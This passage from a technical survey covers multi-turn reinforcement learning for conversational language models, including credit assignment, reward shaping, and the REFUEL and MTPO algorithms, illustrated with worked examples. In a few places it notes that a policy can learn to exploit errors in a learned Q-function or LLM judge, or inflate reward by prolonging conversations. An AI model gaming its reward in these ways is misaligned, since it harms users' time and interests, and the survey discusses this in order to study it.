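New logs don't correct underestimates in the same way. If the Q-function wrongly rates clarifying questions as useless, the new policy asks fewer of them, and the next logs contain even less evidence of their value. The developer then has to make the policy explore. Jiang and colleagues suggest instructing the model to randomly vary its tone, message length or emoji use during data collection.

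Exploring throughout a conversation makes the Monte Carlo labels estimate the value of the exploratory policy instead of the normal one. Developers can correct for this with TD learning or by reweighting the data. They could also explore in only one turn and use the normal policy for the rest. The label for the exploratory reply is then still valid, because a Q-value is the expected return from taking any given action and following the normal policy afterward.

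### Making the problem smaller

A Q-function that reads full transcripts has to learn which of thousands of words matter. Two other methods replace the transcript with a list of numbers.

*Efficient RL for optimizing conversation level outcomes with an LLM-based tutor* (Nam, Gottesman and colleagues, 2025) reduces a tutoring conversation to 25 numbers. Claude 3 Sonnet answers a fixed list of questions about the transcript, such as whether the student is asking for something or sounds positive. Other models estimate how much mathematics the student has contributed. The policy then chooses whether to instruct, encourage, refocus the student or ask a question, and a language model writes the corresponding message.

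This resembles NJFun, the telephone system described earlier, which chose between two options using seven features. The policy is small enough to train without specialised chips. Nam and colleagues trained it on 3,000 conversations about a single problem on average speed, with Claude writing both sides. The reward was 1 if the student solved the problem within 20 turns and −1 otherwise. To cover more situations, they also used estimated Q-values to find promising alternative actions and simulated what would follow.

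A later version, *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Multi-turn Student Outcomes with LLM Tutors*, reports outcomes 50% better than with prompting alone on GSM8K, a collection of school math problems. Its students were also simulated. The policy has to choose the same action for two students who differ only in ways that the 25 numbers omit, such as the exact mistake they are making.

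*Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a review, reports that a high school spent five months using a language model tutor with reinforcement learning that chose each student's next exercise. These students did better on a final exam, taken without help, than students who worked through a fixed sequence. This is some evidence that reinforcement learning can help choose exercises, but it does not show that a policy can learn from 25 numbers what a tutor should say next.

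*Broaden Your SCOPE! Efficient Multi-turn Conversation Planning for LLMs using Semantic Space* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) presents SCOPE, a method that still simulates the future but predicts embeddings instead of writing messages. Embeddings are long lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. One model, trained on recorded chats, predicts how the next reply and the user's response will change the embedding. Another predicts the reward at each point.

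During a real conversation, a language model drafts several replies. SCOPE explores many possible futures for each, spending more time on the promising ones, and sends the reply with the highest estimated value. The language model does not change.

Chen and colleagues tested SCOPE on 100 conversation openings, with a language model playing the user for five turns. SCOPE earned a higher reward with one second of planning per reply than a search that wrote out the simulated messages did with 70 seconds. Looking more than about four turns ahead brought little further benefit.

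One of the two rewards was for keeping the conversation free of harmful content. The other was the total length of the user's messages, which SCOPE increased by about 150 tokens on average. Chen and colleagues treat length as a sign of engagement, but users also write more when they have to repeat themselves. SCOPE uses the same prediction model regardless of which language model writes the replies, so its forecasts may be less accurate for a system that differs from those in the recorded chats.

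### Prediction compared with forward sampling

Once the Q-function has been trained, predicting the outcome takes much less compute than simulating it. In the negotiation experiments, each round's logs contain up to about 2,000 replies by the policy, which gives GRPO up to about 2,000 points to train on. At each point, forward sampling with eight candidates, three continuations of each and a window of two would generate 96 more messages. That adds up to about 192,000 messages, compared with about 4,000 in the logs.

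The savings depend on having suitable logs. A new product has none, and an existing product's logs may contain few successful outcomes. If 1% of conversations lead to a sale, 400 conversations contain about four sales. A developer with a simulator can generate as many conversations as the budget allows, including ones that follow replies no deployed assistant has given.

| | Forward sampling | Learned prediction |
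|---|---|---|
| Cost of scoring a reply | Several simulated conversations | One pass through a network |
| What it requires | A user simulator | Many finished conversations, preferably from the current policy |
| Error that more computation reduces | Random differences between continuations | Little, once the network has fitted the logs |
| Error that remains | Unrealistic users and turns beyond the window | Wrong estimates for rare replies |

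Running a Q-function again on the same dialogue gives the same estimate, so averaging repeated runs does not reduce its errors. The policy can learn to exploit those errors, just as it can exploit the biases of an LLM judge.

The main advantage of prediction is that it can learn from real users. The experiments with IterPO, ArCHer and the 25-number tutor all used simulated conversations or games, so they do not yet show how large that advantage is.

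Developers can also combine the two methods by simulating a few turns and using a Q-function to estimate the rest. In the earlier example with four possible goals, a window of one turn gave the first question a score of −0.2 because the simulation stopped before the assistant could answer. An accurate Q-function would predict the final reward of 0.8 at that point, without another simulated turn.

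## How can one finished conversation give a score to each turn?

The method of estimating a reply's advantage that takes the least compute is to run several complete conversations from the same opening, compare their final scores, and give every reply in a conversation the same advantage. It doesn't require the extra simulated turns of forward sampling or the second network that must be trained for a Q-function. GRPO uses this method by default when its outputs are whole conversations.

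Suppose an assistant talks four times with the same simulated user, who has just lost a job. After each turn, a judge rates how calm the user is from 0 to 10. The user starts at 0, and the final rating is the conversation-level reward. (These numbers are invented.)

| Conversation | After turn 1 | After turn 2 | After turn 3 | After turn 4 | GRPO advantage of every reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
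| A | 3 | 1 | 6 | 9 | +1 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 7 | 9 | +1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| D | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | −1 |

In the second turn of conversation A, the assistant tells the user to stop complaining, and the rating falls from 3 to 1. The next two replies repair the damage. Because the conversation ends well, the harmful reply gets an advantage of +1 and training makes it more likely. In conversation D, the second reply raises the rating by 2, but training makes it less likely.

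Working out how much each turn contributed to the final result is called credit assignment. GRPO relies on averaging across conversations to do this. If a remark harms the result, conversations that contain it score lower on average, so training will eventually discourage it.

This is slow because the other replies also affect the final rating. Suppose each reply's effect on the rating varies independently with a standard deviation of 2, and the remark lowers the rating by 2 on average. After four turns, the final rating has a standard deviation of 4, and a conversation with the remark gets a higher rating than one without it 36% of the time. Separating the two averages by two standard errors takes 32 conversations of each kind. With 30 turns, it takes 240 of each. If we could observe the effect of that reply directly, eight of each would be enough, however long the conversation.

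### When extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged

A reward for each turn would speed up learning, but it can also change what the policy learns to do. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the example of a soccer-playing program that earns a bonus for touching the ball and might learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses avoid this problem. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which is usually a rough guess at how promising the state is. The bonus for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is

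$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Adding this bonus to the original reward never changes which policy is best, even if the guesses are poor. Bonuses of any other form can change it.

The proof works because the bonuses cancel. With a $\gamma$ of 1, moving from a potential of 3 to one of 6 earns 3 points, and moving back loses 3. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that over a conversation of $T$ turns, the discounted bonuses add up to $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$. The policy can affect only the final potential, so the potential must be zero wherever an episode ends, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes.

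In conversation A, let the potential be the calmness rating and let $\gamma$ be 1. The first three bonuses are 3, −2 and 5. In the last turn the potential falls from 6 to 0, so the bonus is −6, and the final reward of 9 brings that turn's total to 3. The four rewards are 3, −2, 5 and 3, which are the changes in the rating from turn to turn. Rewarding these changes is therefore equivalent to rewarding the final rating, provided each reply gets credit for its own change and all later ones.

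That condition matters when a good reply lowers the rating at first. Suppose comforting the user raises the rating by 2 and the next reply raises it by 1. Asking a painful question about what happened lowers the rating by 1, but the user's answer lets the assistant give advice that raises it by 5. The changes total 4 for the question and 3 for the comfort. If each reply's score is only its own change, the question gets −1 and the comfort gets 2, so the policy learns to comfort the user.

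Immediate credit is safe if the potential accounts for future reward. *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning* (2019) proves this for a potential equal to the state's value under the best policy. The expected immediate reward, including the bonus, is then zero for the best action and negative for any other. A potential like this would rise as soon as the assistant asked the painful question, while a rating of the user's current mood would fall.

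Some per-turn rewards are not changes in a potential. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that repeated bonuses can favour longer episodes. For example, an assistant that receives 0.1 for every sympathetic reply can increase its total reward by keeping the user talking.

Developers can also train a network to provide the potential. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping* cites a proof that the guarantee still holds when the potential changes over time. *Length Value Model* (2026) nevertheless recommends keeping the network fixed, because the standard guarantee does not directly cover a network trained alongside the policy. The bonuses cancel only if the potential added on arriving at a state equals the one subtracted on leaving it. Scoring each conversation with a single version of the network ensures this.

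### Rewards from the user's changing state

*MICA* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026; called MAPO in an earlier version) trains assistants for emotional support with a reward based on changes in the user's state. A judge tracks three of the user's needs: to feel understood, to receive emotional comfort and to get help moving forward. Together, these needs form a point in three-dimensional space, where the origin means all three are met. If $d_t$ is the distance from the origin after turn $t$, the reward is $r_t = d_{t-1} - d_t$.

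Each reply also has a return $G_t$, the discounted sum of its own reward and all later ones. Its advantage combines the two:

$$A_t = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{G_t - \mu_t}{\sigma_t} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{r_t - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

Here $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the mean and standard deviation of the returns at turn $t$ across conversations with the same opening, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the immediate rewards over all turns of those conversations.

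In conversation A, the rating rises by 6 from the start of turn 2 to the end. The average for the four conversations is 5, so the return alone would still favour the harmful reply, with an advantage of 0.63. The immediate part is −2.54, because the rating fell by 2 when the average change was +1.75. Together they give −0.95. (This uses a $\gamma$ of 1.)

However, the second turns start from different states. The user's rating before turn 2 was 3 in conversation A and 1 in conversation C, so C had more room for improvement. Forward sampling avoids this problem by continuing every candidate from the same transcript.

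The researchers trained four models on 727 scenarios, with Qwen3-235B as both user and judge. They tested the models on EMPA, a set of 30 emotional support cases, with Gemini 2.5 Pro in both roles. The GRPO baseline uses the same per-turn rewards but adds them up and gives every turn the total, so the comparison isolates the effect of credit assignment. In the "own change only" version, each reply gets credit only for its immediate reward.

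| Model | Original | GRPO | Own change only | MICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.7 | 28.2 | 50.3 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.3 | 33.7 | 36.9 | 41.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 53.5 | 56.8 | 62.8 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 68.9 | 73.6 | 78.3 | 84.2 |

MICA scored 7.8 to 30.0 points higher than GRPO, with standard deviations of at most 1.8 across three training runs. Immediate credit alone produced between 41% and 74% of this gain. The returns alone scored 54.5 on Qwen2.5-7B and 36.1 on Qwen3-8B. Combining immediate credit with the returns beat using either alone on both models.

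On Qwen3-8B, using the change in distance as the immediate reward also gave a higher score (38.5) than using the distance itself (18.2). Users are usually closer to the origin late in a conversation, so rewarding the distance itself gives late replies high rewards whatever they contribute.

MICA does not exactly preserve the objective of leaving the user in the best final state. With a $\gamma$ of 0.95, an improvement 29 turns later adds only 23% of its size to a reply's return, and the immediate part of the advantage ignores later turns. When the researchers put more weight on the returns, the average conversation on EMPA grew from 26.9 turns to 32.3. They interpret the longer conversations as sustained support, but the reward does not penalize taking more of the user's time.

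#### Moving credit between turns

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EIBench*, keep the final outcome as the main reward and use changes in the user's state only to move credit between turns. Their simulator updates two numbers after each reply, one for the user's negative emotion and one for the relationship with the assistant. The per-turn reward $r_t$ is the average improvement in the two. If $A^{\text{out}}$ is the usual GRPO advantage from the final outcome, each reply gets

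$$A_t = A^{\text{out}} + \alpha\,(r_t - \bar r),$$

where $\bar r$ is the average per-turn reward in that conversation and $\alpha$ is a weight. The added terms sum to zero, so the average advantage in the conversation stays at $A^{\text{out}}$. Without subtracting $\bar r$, a conversation in which the user improved would get extra credit on every turn, on top of its credit for the outcome.

The benchmark has 2,009 training scenarios and 213 test scenarios. Some users need comfort, while others pressure the assistant, for example by demanding a refund after the deadline. A score of 0 means the user ended in the state they started in, and 100 means a realistic good outcome.

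| Version of Qwen3-8B | All scenarios | User needs comfort | User applies pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −22.4 | −43.3 | −21.4 |
| Outcome only | −4.9 | −6.2 | −16.0 |
| Outcome and per-turn rewards, not centred | +10.0 | +23.6 | −2.0 |
| Outcome and centred per-turn rewards | +22.4 | +43.5 | +0.2 |

Training Qwen3-8B used about 32,000 conversations, or 16 per scenario, so little averaging is possible within a scenario. Training on the outcome alone stopped improving after about 80 of the 250 steps.

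The final model also improved from −23.7 to +16.6 with a different simulator, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In one refund scenario, the original model kept repeating the 14-day rule. The trained model asked what had gone wrong, then offered to log a fix request and give the user credit for the wasted time. The reward depends on the simulated user's reaction, so it does not measure whether the company would honour such an offer.

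Centring doesn't change a conversation's average advantage, and in that sense Zhu and colleagues are right that it gives credit to turns without changing the outcome signal. But it can change what the policy learns, because a reply that makes a later turn go well raises the mean $\bar r$, which lowers the reply's own credit.

If GRPO compares one conversation containing the painful question with one containing the comfort, their outcome advantages are +1 and −1, respectively. Adding the per-turn rewards with a weight of 0.4 per rating point gives totals of −0.2 and −0.8, so the question still ranks higher. With a weight of 0.8, the totals are −1.4 and −0.6, so the comfort ranks higher. In the experiments, scores rose as $\alpha$ increased to between 10 and 15, then fell at 20. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the larger weight gave the per-turn rewards too much influence.

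### Inferring per-turn rewards from the outcome

The judge in both of these methods has to report the user's state after every reply. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, need only the final outcome. They train a second language model, called an implicit process reward model, to detect which replies tend to occur in successful conversations. It starts as a copy of the policy. A reply's score is

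$$m_k = \beta \sum_{t} \log \frac{\pi_{\phi}(y_{k,t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{k,t})},$$

where $y_{k,t}$ is token $t$ of the reply in turn $k$, $\pi_{\phi}$ is the probability under the second model given everything before that token, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under a frozen reference model. The score is positive if the second model finds the reply more probable than the reference model does. Training adjusts the second model until the sum of a conversation's scores predicts its outcome.

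The training data don't label individual turns. The model can still learn to tell them apart, because replies that occur mostly in successful conversations need high scores for the sums to match the conversations' outcomes. Scores for single tokens fluctuated a lot during training, but the ranking of turns by their total token scores was much more stable.

The size of the scores still drifts during training. A normalised version, Norm-ITPO, therefore uses the scores only to divide the outcome $R$ between the turns:

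$$c_k = R \cdot \frac{e^{m_k/\eta}}{\sum_j e^{m_j/\eta}}.$$

A small $\eta$ gives nearly all the credit to the highest-scoring turn, and a large $\eta$ divides it almost equally. Suppose conversation A has an outcome of 0.9, its four replies have scores of 1, −1, 2 and 1, and $\eta$ is 1. The replies' shares of the 0.9 are then about 0.19, 0.03, 0.50 and 0.19. The harmful second reply still gets a positive share, but GRPO compares it with the second replies in the other conversations, and its advantage is negative if their shares are larger.

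The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on three tasks, with a larger Qwen model playing the user. In mathematics tutoring, a student reveals the problem bit by bit; in document writing, the user wants a particular article; and in medical recommendation, a patient describes symptoms. The scores below combine task performance with a penalty of about 5 points per 1,000 tokens. All trained versions were trained with GRPO.

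| How each turn gets credit | Mathematics | Documents | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 17.3 | 12.9 | 24.1 |
| Same outcome for every turn | 21.4 | 37.3 | 61.7 |
| Random split of the outcome | 20.7 | 36.0 | 58.6 |
| Split by an LLM judge | 22.6 | 37.2 | 60.6 |
| Implicit scores for each token | 24.5 | 34.0 | 53.1 |
| ITPO | 23.5 | 39.9 | 63.1 |
| Norm-ITPO | 26.8 | 37.9 | 68.7 |

Norm-ITPO beat uniform credit by 5.4 points in mathematics and 7.0 in medicine, but by only 0.6 on documents. Part of the gain can come from shorter replies. With RLOO, an algorithm similar to GRPO, uniform credit and ITPO both solved 29.06% of the mathematics problems, and ITPO scored higher only because it used 580 tokens instead of 1,440.

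Three experts also marked the best and worst turn in each of 32 conversations. Norm-ITPO matched 48 of the 64 labels and ITPO matched 47, compared with 16 expected by chance. Gemini 3 Pro matched 58, so a strong LLM judge might assign credit better than either method. The training comparison used a much smaller judge, Qwen2.5-14B.

Norm-ITPO's shares add up to the original outcome, but its GRPO and RLOO versions score each reply only by its own share, so training can favour the worse choice. Suppose asking a question leads to an outcome of 0.9 and the question gets a fifth of it, or 0.18. If a hasty answer leads to an outcome of 0.5 and gets two fifths of it, the answer scores 0.20, more than the question. The PPO version reduces this problem by also counting the shares of later replies.

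The unnormalised scores are less vulnerable in principle because a running total of them approximates a Q-value. Each score therefore estimates how much a reply changed the expected outcome, including its effects on later turns. Immediate credit is safe with these scores, but only if the estimates are accurate.

### Keeping the conversation's average advantage

*Profile-Driven User Simulation via Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Rewards for Task-Oriented Dialogues* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2026) also adjusts the credit of each turn, but trains the user simulator rather than the assistant. The simulator, ProfileSim, plays customers who receive sales calls about financial products.

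Half of each turn's reward is a score for how well the simulated customer matches an assigned profile over the whole conversation. The other half rates the individual message for qualities such as coherence and natural speech. If $r_{i,t}$ is the reward for turn $t$ of conversation $i$, and $R_i$ is the average over that conversation's turns, the advantage is

$$A_{i,t} = \frac{r_{i,t} - \mu_R}{\sigma_R},$$

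where $\mu_R$ and $\sigma_R$ are the mean and standard deviation of $R_i$ across the group. Averaging $A_{i,t}$ over a conversation gives $(R_i - \mu_R)/\sigma_R$, which is the advantage that ordinary GRPO would give to every turn.

The table applies the formulas to the changes in conversation A, with a $\gamma$ of 1 for MICA and a weight of 0.4 per rating point for EIBench's centred version.

| Turn | Change in rating | GRPO | MICA | EIBench, centred | ProfileSim |
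|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.30 | 2.50 |
| 2 | −2 | 1.00 | −0.95 | −0.70 | −7.50 |
| 3 | +5 | 1.00 | 1.82 | 2.10 | 6.50 |
| 4 | +3 | 1.00 | 1.09 | 1.30 | 2.50 |
| Average | +2.25 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

ProfileSim's formula gives such large values here because conversation averages vary much less than single turns (standard deviations of 0.5 and 1.48). In the actual training, every turn of a conversation gets the same profile score, which makes the differences between turns smaller.

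Keeping the average does not preserve the objective, because a message gets credit for improving the profile score but not for raising the ratings of later messages. If the rewards were the changes in rating, the formula would score the comfort higher than the painful question.

The trained simulator matched its profiles better than a version that had only imitated real customers (92.6 versus 84.3 out of 100) and sounded more natural (4.97 versus 4.46 out of 5). Both measures were part of the training reward. Its ability to predict what real customers said barely changed (a perplexity of 17.49 versus 17.52). Li, Chang and colleagues did not report a version with uniform credit, so it is unclear whether the adjustment helped.

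## How do the estimates change the policy?

An optimisation algorithm uses the scores of sampled replies to make some replies more likely and others less. DPO requires only the ranking of two replies, PPO requires a number for each reply, and regression methods require the difference between two scores. When the scores are noisy, the choice of algorithm can determine which reply the policy learns to give.

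### What each algorithm needs

DPO trains on pairs of replies to the same conversation history, a preferred reply $a^+$ and a rejected reply $a^-$. Training changes the quantity

$$D = \log\frac{\pi(a^+ \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^+ \mid s)} - \log\frac{\pi(a^- \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^- \mid s)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen reference copy of the model. $D$ measures how far the policy has moved towards the preferred reply. The loss is $\log(1 + e^{-\beta D})$, and a smaller $\beta$ allows larger changes. The scores do not appear in it, so a pair with Q-values of 0.72 and 0.5 has the same effect as a pair with 0.51 and 0.5.

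PPO scales its update by each reply's advantage, so it needs a score and an estimate of the state value. Gao and colleagues left PPO out of their experiments because the extra network that estimates state values takes a lot of memory. CollabLLM used its sampled continuations with both DPO and PPO, and neither was better on all three tasks.

GRPO also takes numbers, but it subtracts the group's mean and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a group contains one clarifying question and nine guesses, each scored with its exact Q-value from the football example. The question gets an advantage of 3 and each guess gets −0.33. These advantages would be the same if the Q-values differed by 0.02 instead of 0.22. If every member of a group has the same score, the policy learns nothing from that group. When conversations are scored as success or failure and 95% succeed, this happens in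 66% of groups of eight.

Regression methods train $D$ to match the difference between two scores. They can learn from a single continuation per reply in cases where DPO goes wrong. Suppose a developer samples one conversation that starts with the clarifying question and one that starts with the guess:

| After the question | After the guess | Probability | Question's score minus guess's score |
|---|---|---|---|
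| Right | Right | 0.41 | −0.1 |
| Right | Wrong | 0.41 | +0.9 |
| Wrong | Right | 0.09 | −1.1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.09 | −0.1 |

The guess wins 59% of these comparisons, but the question scores 0.22 higher on average. If the policy initially asks 10% of the time, DPO with a $\beta$ of 0.1 would reduce this to 0.3%, while regression with an equally strong restraint on change would raise it to 50%.

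### Why shared errors cancel

Suppose an LLM judge scores every conversation with a rude user 0.3 too low. The estimates for asking and guessing become 0.42 and 0.20, but the difference is still 0.22. More generally, if an estimate equals the true Q-value plus an error that depends only on the history, subtracting one reply's estimate from another's removes the error.

The error does not affect DPO's rankings either, and GRPO removes it by subtracting the group average. PPO subtracts the state value predicted by its second network, which removes the error only after that network has learned it. Until then, every reply to the rude user appears worse than average, so PPO makes all of those replies less likely.

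The policy needs only the difference between two replies' Q-values, and Gao and colleagues prove that this difference can be easier to predict than the Q-values themselves. In their example, two replies both earn a reward of 1, but a very simple model can output only opposite numbers for them, such as 0.4 and −0.4. The model's best prediction is 0 for both, which underestimates each reward by 1 but correctly predicts a difference of 0.

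An error that depends on the reply does not cancel when replies are compared. If the judge adds 0.3 to any confident guess, guessing scores 0.8 and beats asking. Similarly, a simulated user who patiently answers every question inflates the value of asking but not of guessing.

The replies being compared must also share a history. When GRPO compares complete conversations, they share only the opening, so by the third turn an error tied to one history can distort the comparison. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) notes that free-text conversations rarely return to an identical state. It describes an algorithm, STAGPO, that groups turns by a description of the state that the assistant itself writes. Each turn gets credit for its return relative to the group's average, in addition to GRPO's advantage for the whole conversation. Errors cancel to the extent that the grouped histories are alike.

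### How REFUEL works

Gao and colleagues call their regression method REFUEL, short for "regressing the relative future". Each round starts with the current policy $\pi_t$ and looks for a new policy that raises the average Q-value without changing too much:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[Q^{\pi_t}(s,a)\big] - \frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_t).$$

A larger $\eta$ permits larger changes. The solution multiplies each reply's probability by a factor that grows with its Q-value:

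$$\pi_{t+1}(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi_t(a \mid s)\, e^{\eta Q^{\pi_t}(s,a)}}{Z(s)}.$$

Dividing by $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Computing $Z(s)$ would require adding up a term for every possible reply, which is infeasible. REFUEL avoids the problem by taking logarithms and solving for the Q-value,

$$Q^{\pi_t}(s,a) = \frac{1}{\eta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(a \mid s)}{\pi_t(a \mid s)} + \log Z(s)\right],$$

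then subtracting the same equation for a second reply $a'$. Both replies have the same history, so $Z(s)$ cancels:

$$Q^{\pi_t}(s,a) - Q^{\pi_t}(s,a') = \frac{1}{\eta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(a \mid s)}{\pi_t(a \mid s)} - \log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(a' \mid s)}{\pi_t(a' \mid s)}\right].$$

The Q-values are still unknown. To estimate their difference, the policy and a user simulator continue the conversation once after each reply, producing the finished conversations $C$ and $C'$. Each continuation is a random draw from the futures that the reply's Q-value averages over, so each final reward equals that Q-value on average. This makes $R(C) - R(C')$ an unbiased estimate of the difference in Q-values for the simulated user.

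Training then minimises the squared gap between the two sides:

$$\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\log\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_t(a \mid s)} - \log\frac{\pi(a' \mid s)}{\pi_t(a' \mid s)}\right] - \big(R(C) - R(C')\big)\right)^2.$$

A single reward difference can be far from the true difference, which is 0.22 in the football example, where single differences range from −1.1 to 0.9. But as with Monte Carlo labels, the noise averages out over many similar pairs. With an $\eta$ of 10, the ideal update multiplies the odds of asking by $e^{2.2}$, or about 9. A policy that asked 10% of the time would then ask 50% of the time.

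REFUEL represents differences in Q-values through changes in the policy's own probabilities, so it needs no separate Q-function. Gao and colleagues prove that if the regression is accurate on average, REFUEL can eventually do almost as well as any policy that the training data cover. The guarantee weakens when a better policy often gives replies that the current one rarely gives. If the current policy never asks clarifying questions, there is no guarantee that it will learn to.

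### REFUEL's results in 2024

Gao and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B. Llama 3.1 70B simulated the user, and an existing reward model scored the finished conversations. For each training pair, they chose a conversation length of one to five turns and a random turn within the conversation. They simulated the whole conversation, then returned to the chosen turn and generated a second reply and ending. Each pair requires at most two simulated conversations, whereas forward sampling with eight candidate replies and three continuations per reply requires 24. They ran two rounds of about 64,000 pairs, with new conversations for each round.

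GPT-4 then compared each resulting model with the original Llama 3 8B on 500 test prompts. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each new model's conversation at different points, so 50% means no improvement.

| Model | Turn 1 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Average, turns 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70.4% | 61.0% | 53.0% | 55.4% | 61.2% |
| REFUEL, first round | 54.6% | 57.8% | 56.2% | 59.4% | 56.3% |
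| REFUEL, second round | 55.2% | 58.8% | 57.2% | 58.6% | 56.6% |

The small REFUEL model overtook the 70B model, which is almost nine times its size, at turns four and five, although the 70B model had the higher average. The lead at turn five was 3.2 to 4.0 points. If we treat the results as independent samples, the difference has a standard error of about 3.1 points, so the lead could be chance. The trend across turns is more informative, because the 70B model's advantage over the original model shrank as conversations got longer, while REFUEL's grew.

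Gao and colleagues also found that the model trained with REFUEL built on earlier turns instead of starting the solution again. In their example, a problem about tiling a floor, the model repeats no calculations, but it converts 7 m 77 cm to 877 cm instead of 777 cm in its first step, so a better-organised conversation can still give a wrong answer.

### On-policy histories and future reward

REFUEL differs from ordinary single-reply training in that its histories come from the current policy and its scores cover the rest of the conversation.

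The histories matter because of covariate shift, a mismatch between the conversation histories a model is trained on and those it has to continue in use. Suppose a developer trains a weak tutor to write the next reply in transcripts by a stronger one, where the earlier explanations are nearly always correct. In use, the weak tutor has to continue from its own explanations, some of which are wrong, and its training included few examples of correcting them. One mistake can make the history less like the training transcripts and lead to another mistake, so the problem tends to grow with the length of the conversation.

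Gao and colleagues tested the two features separately with three loss functions. The table shows win rates at turn five. "Last reply only" means training changes only the last reply of each conversation, so there are no future turns to consider.

| Loss | Recorded histories, last reply only | On-policy histories, last reply only | Recorded histories, future reward | On-policy histories, future reward |
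|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 42.6% | 46.2% | 47.8% | not tested |
| DPO | 48.8% | 52.4% | 49.2% | not tested |
| Squared loss | 48.4% | 57.8% | 54.6% | 59.4% and 58.6% (REFUEL) |

On-policy histories alone added between 3.6 and 9.4 points, and future reward alone added between 0.4 and 6.2. With the squared loss and on-policy histories, future reward added another 0.8 to 1.6 points at turn five, which is less than the sampling error. Averaged over all five turns, it added 2.1 to 2.4 points.

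The gain from on-policy histories could also come from training on more five-turn conversations. Only about 3% of the examples with recorded histories had five turns, compared with 20% of the on-policy ones, a roughly sixfold difference. The experiment cannot separate the effect of this difference from that of covariate shift.

A second experiment used the human questions from two existing datasets in their original order. This fixed the length of each conversation, but it also meant that the assistant's replies could not change what the user did next. REFUEL won 82.8% of comparisons with the original model on Anthropic's collection of helpful and harmless dialogues, and 79.6% on UltraInteract, a collection of reasoning tasks. The best alternatives, which both trained the last reply on on-policy histories, won 80.2% and 73.4%.

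Training for future reward on recorded histories did almost as well on Anthropic's dialogues (a 78.6% win rate), but its win rate on UltraInteract was only 34.4%, so it made the model worse than before training. Estimating reward over more future turns does not reliably help if the conversations start from histories that the policy would not produce.

### Preferences between whole conversations

REFUEL requires a numerical reward for each conversation. MTPO, the method by Shani and colleagues, instead uses a preference model that compares two complete conversations. This changes the definition of a Q-value, because the value of a reply now depends on which conversations the resulting one is compared with.

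For a policy $\pi$ and an opponent policy $\pi'$, leaving out a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the Q-value is

$$Q^{\pi,\pi'}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[P(C \succ C')\big].$$

Here $C$ is the conversation that contains reply $a$ and continues with $\pi$, while $C'$ starts again from the opening and is generated by $\pi'$. If a tutor has already upset a student, every possible next reply will have a low Q-value, because most new conversations with the student go better. The best reply is still the one that gives the current conversation the highest chance of beating $C'$.

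MTPO uses self-play, so the opponent is the current policy itself. A conversation with a Q-value of 0.6 would beat 60% of those the policy currently produces. As the policy improves, its opponent does too, so the same conversation may later have a Q-value of only 0.5.

If $\mu$ is the starting model and $\alpha$ is the strength of the penalty for leaving it, the update is

$$\pi_{t+1}(a \mid s) \propto \mu(a \mid s)^{\alpha\eta}\; \pi_t(a \mid s)^{1-\alpha\eta}\; e^{\eta Q(s,a)}.$$

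With an $\alpha$ of 0, this update has the same form as REFUEL's. A larger $\alpha$ pulls the policy back towards the starting model. Shani and colleagues prove that, with exact Q-values, MTPO converges to a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, once the penalty is included in the comparison. The experiments approximate this with a policy network and a second network that predicts one value per turn, as in PPO.

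#### Education Dialogue

To test MTPO, Shani and colleagues created Education Dialogue, in which a teacher explains a topic, such as the Pyramids or supply and demand, to a student. The student prefers a particular way of learning, such as lectures, discussion or practical activities, but the teacher doesn't know which at the start. If the lesson doesn't fit this preference, the student may become anxious, bored or rude.

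Google's Gemini Ultra wrote example conversations and judged pairs of them. The researchers trained small T5 models to play the teacher and the student, then improved only the teacher. The table shows how often Gemini Ultra preferred the first method's conversations in 1,000 comparisons. Multi-turn RLHF uses a Bradley–Terry reward model for whole conversations. MTPO-τ is a version of MTPO whose opponent is a blend of the current policy and the starting model.

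| Comparison | 770 million parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-turn RLHF against single-reply RLHF | 54.8% | 82.0% |
| MTPO-τ against single-reply RLHF | 72.3% | 95.1% |
| MTPO-τ against multi-turn RLHF | 71.2% | 86.1% |

The single-reply version could also learn to look ahead, because Gemini was instructed to choose the reply that would lead to a better conversation. It still lost, and by more with the larger models. But Gemini provided both the training preferences and the final judgments, so the results show how well each method learned Gemini's preferences. Its instructions described a good lesson by qualities such as enthusiasm and active participation, not by whether the student understood the topic, so a high win rate is not evidence that the teacher taught more.

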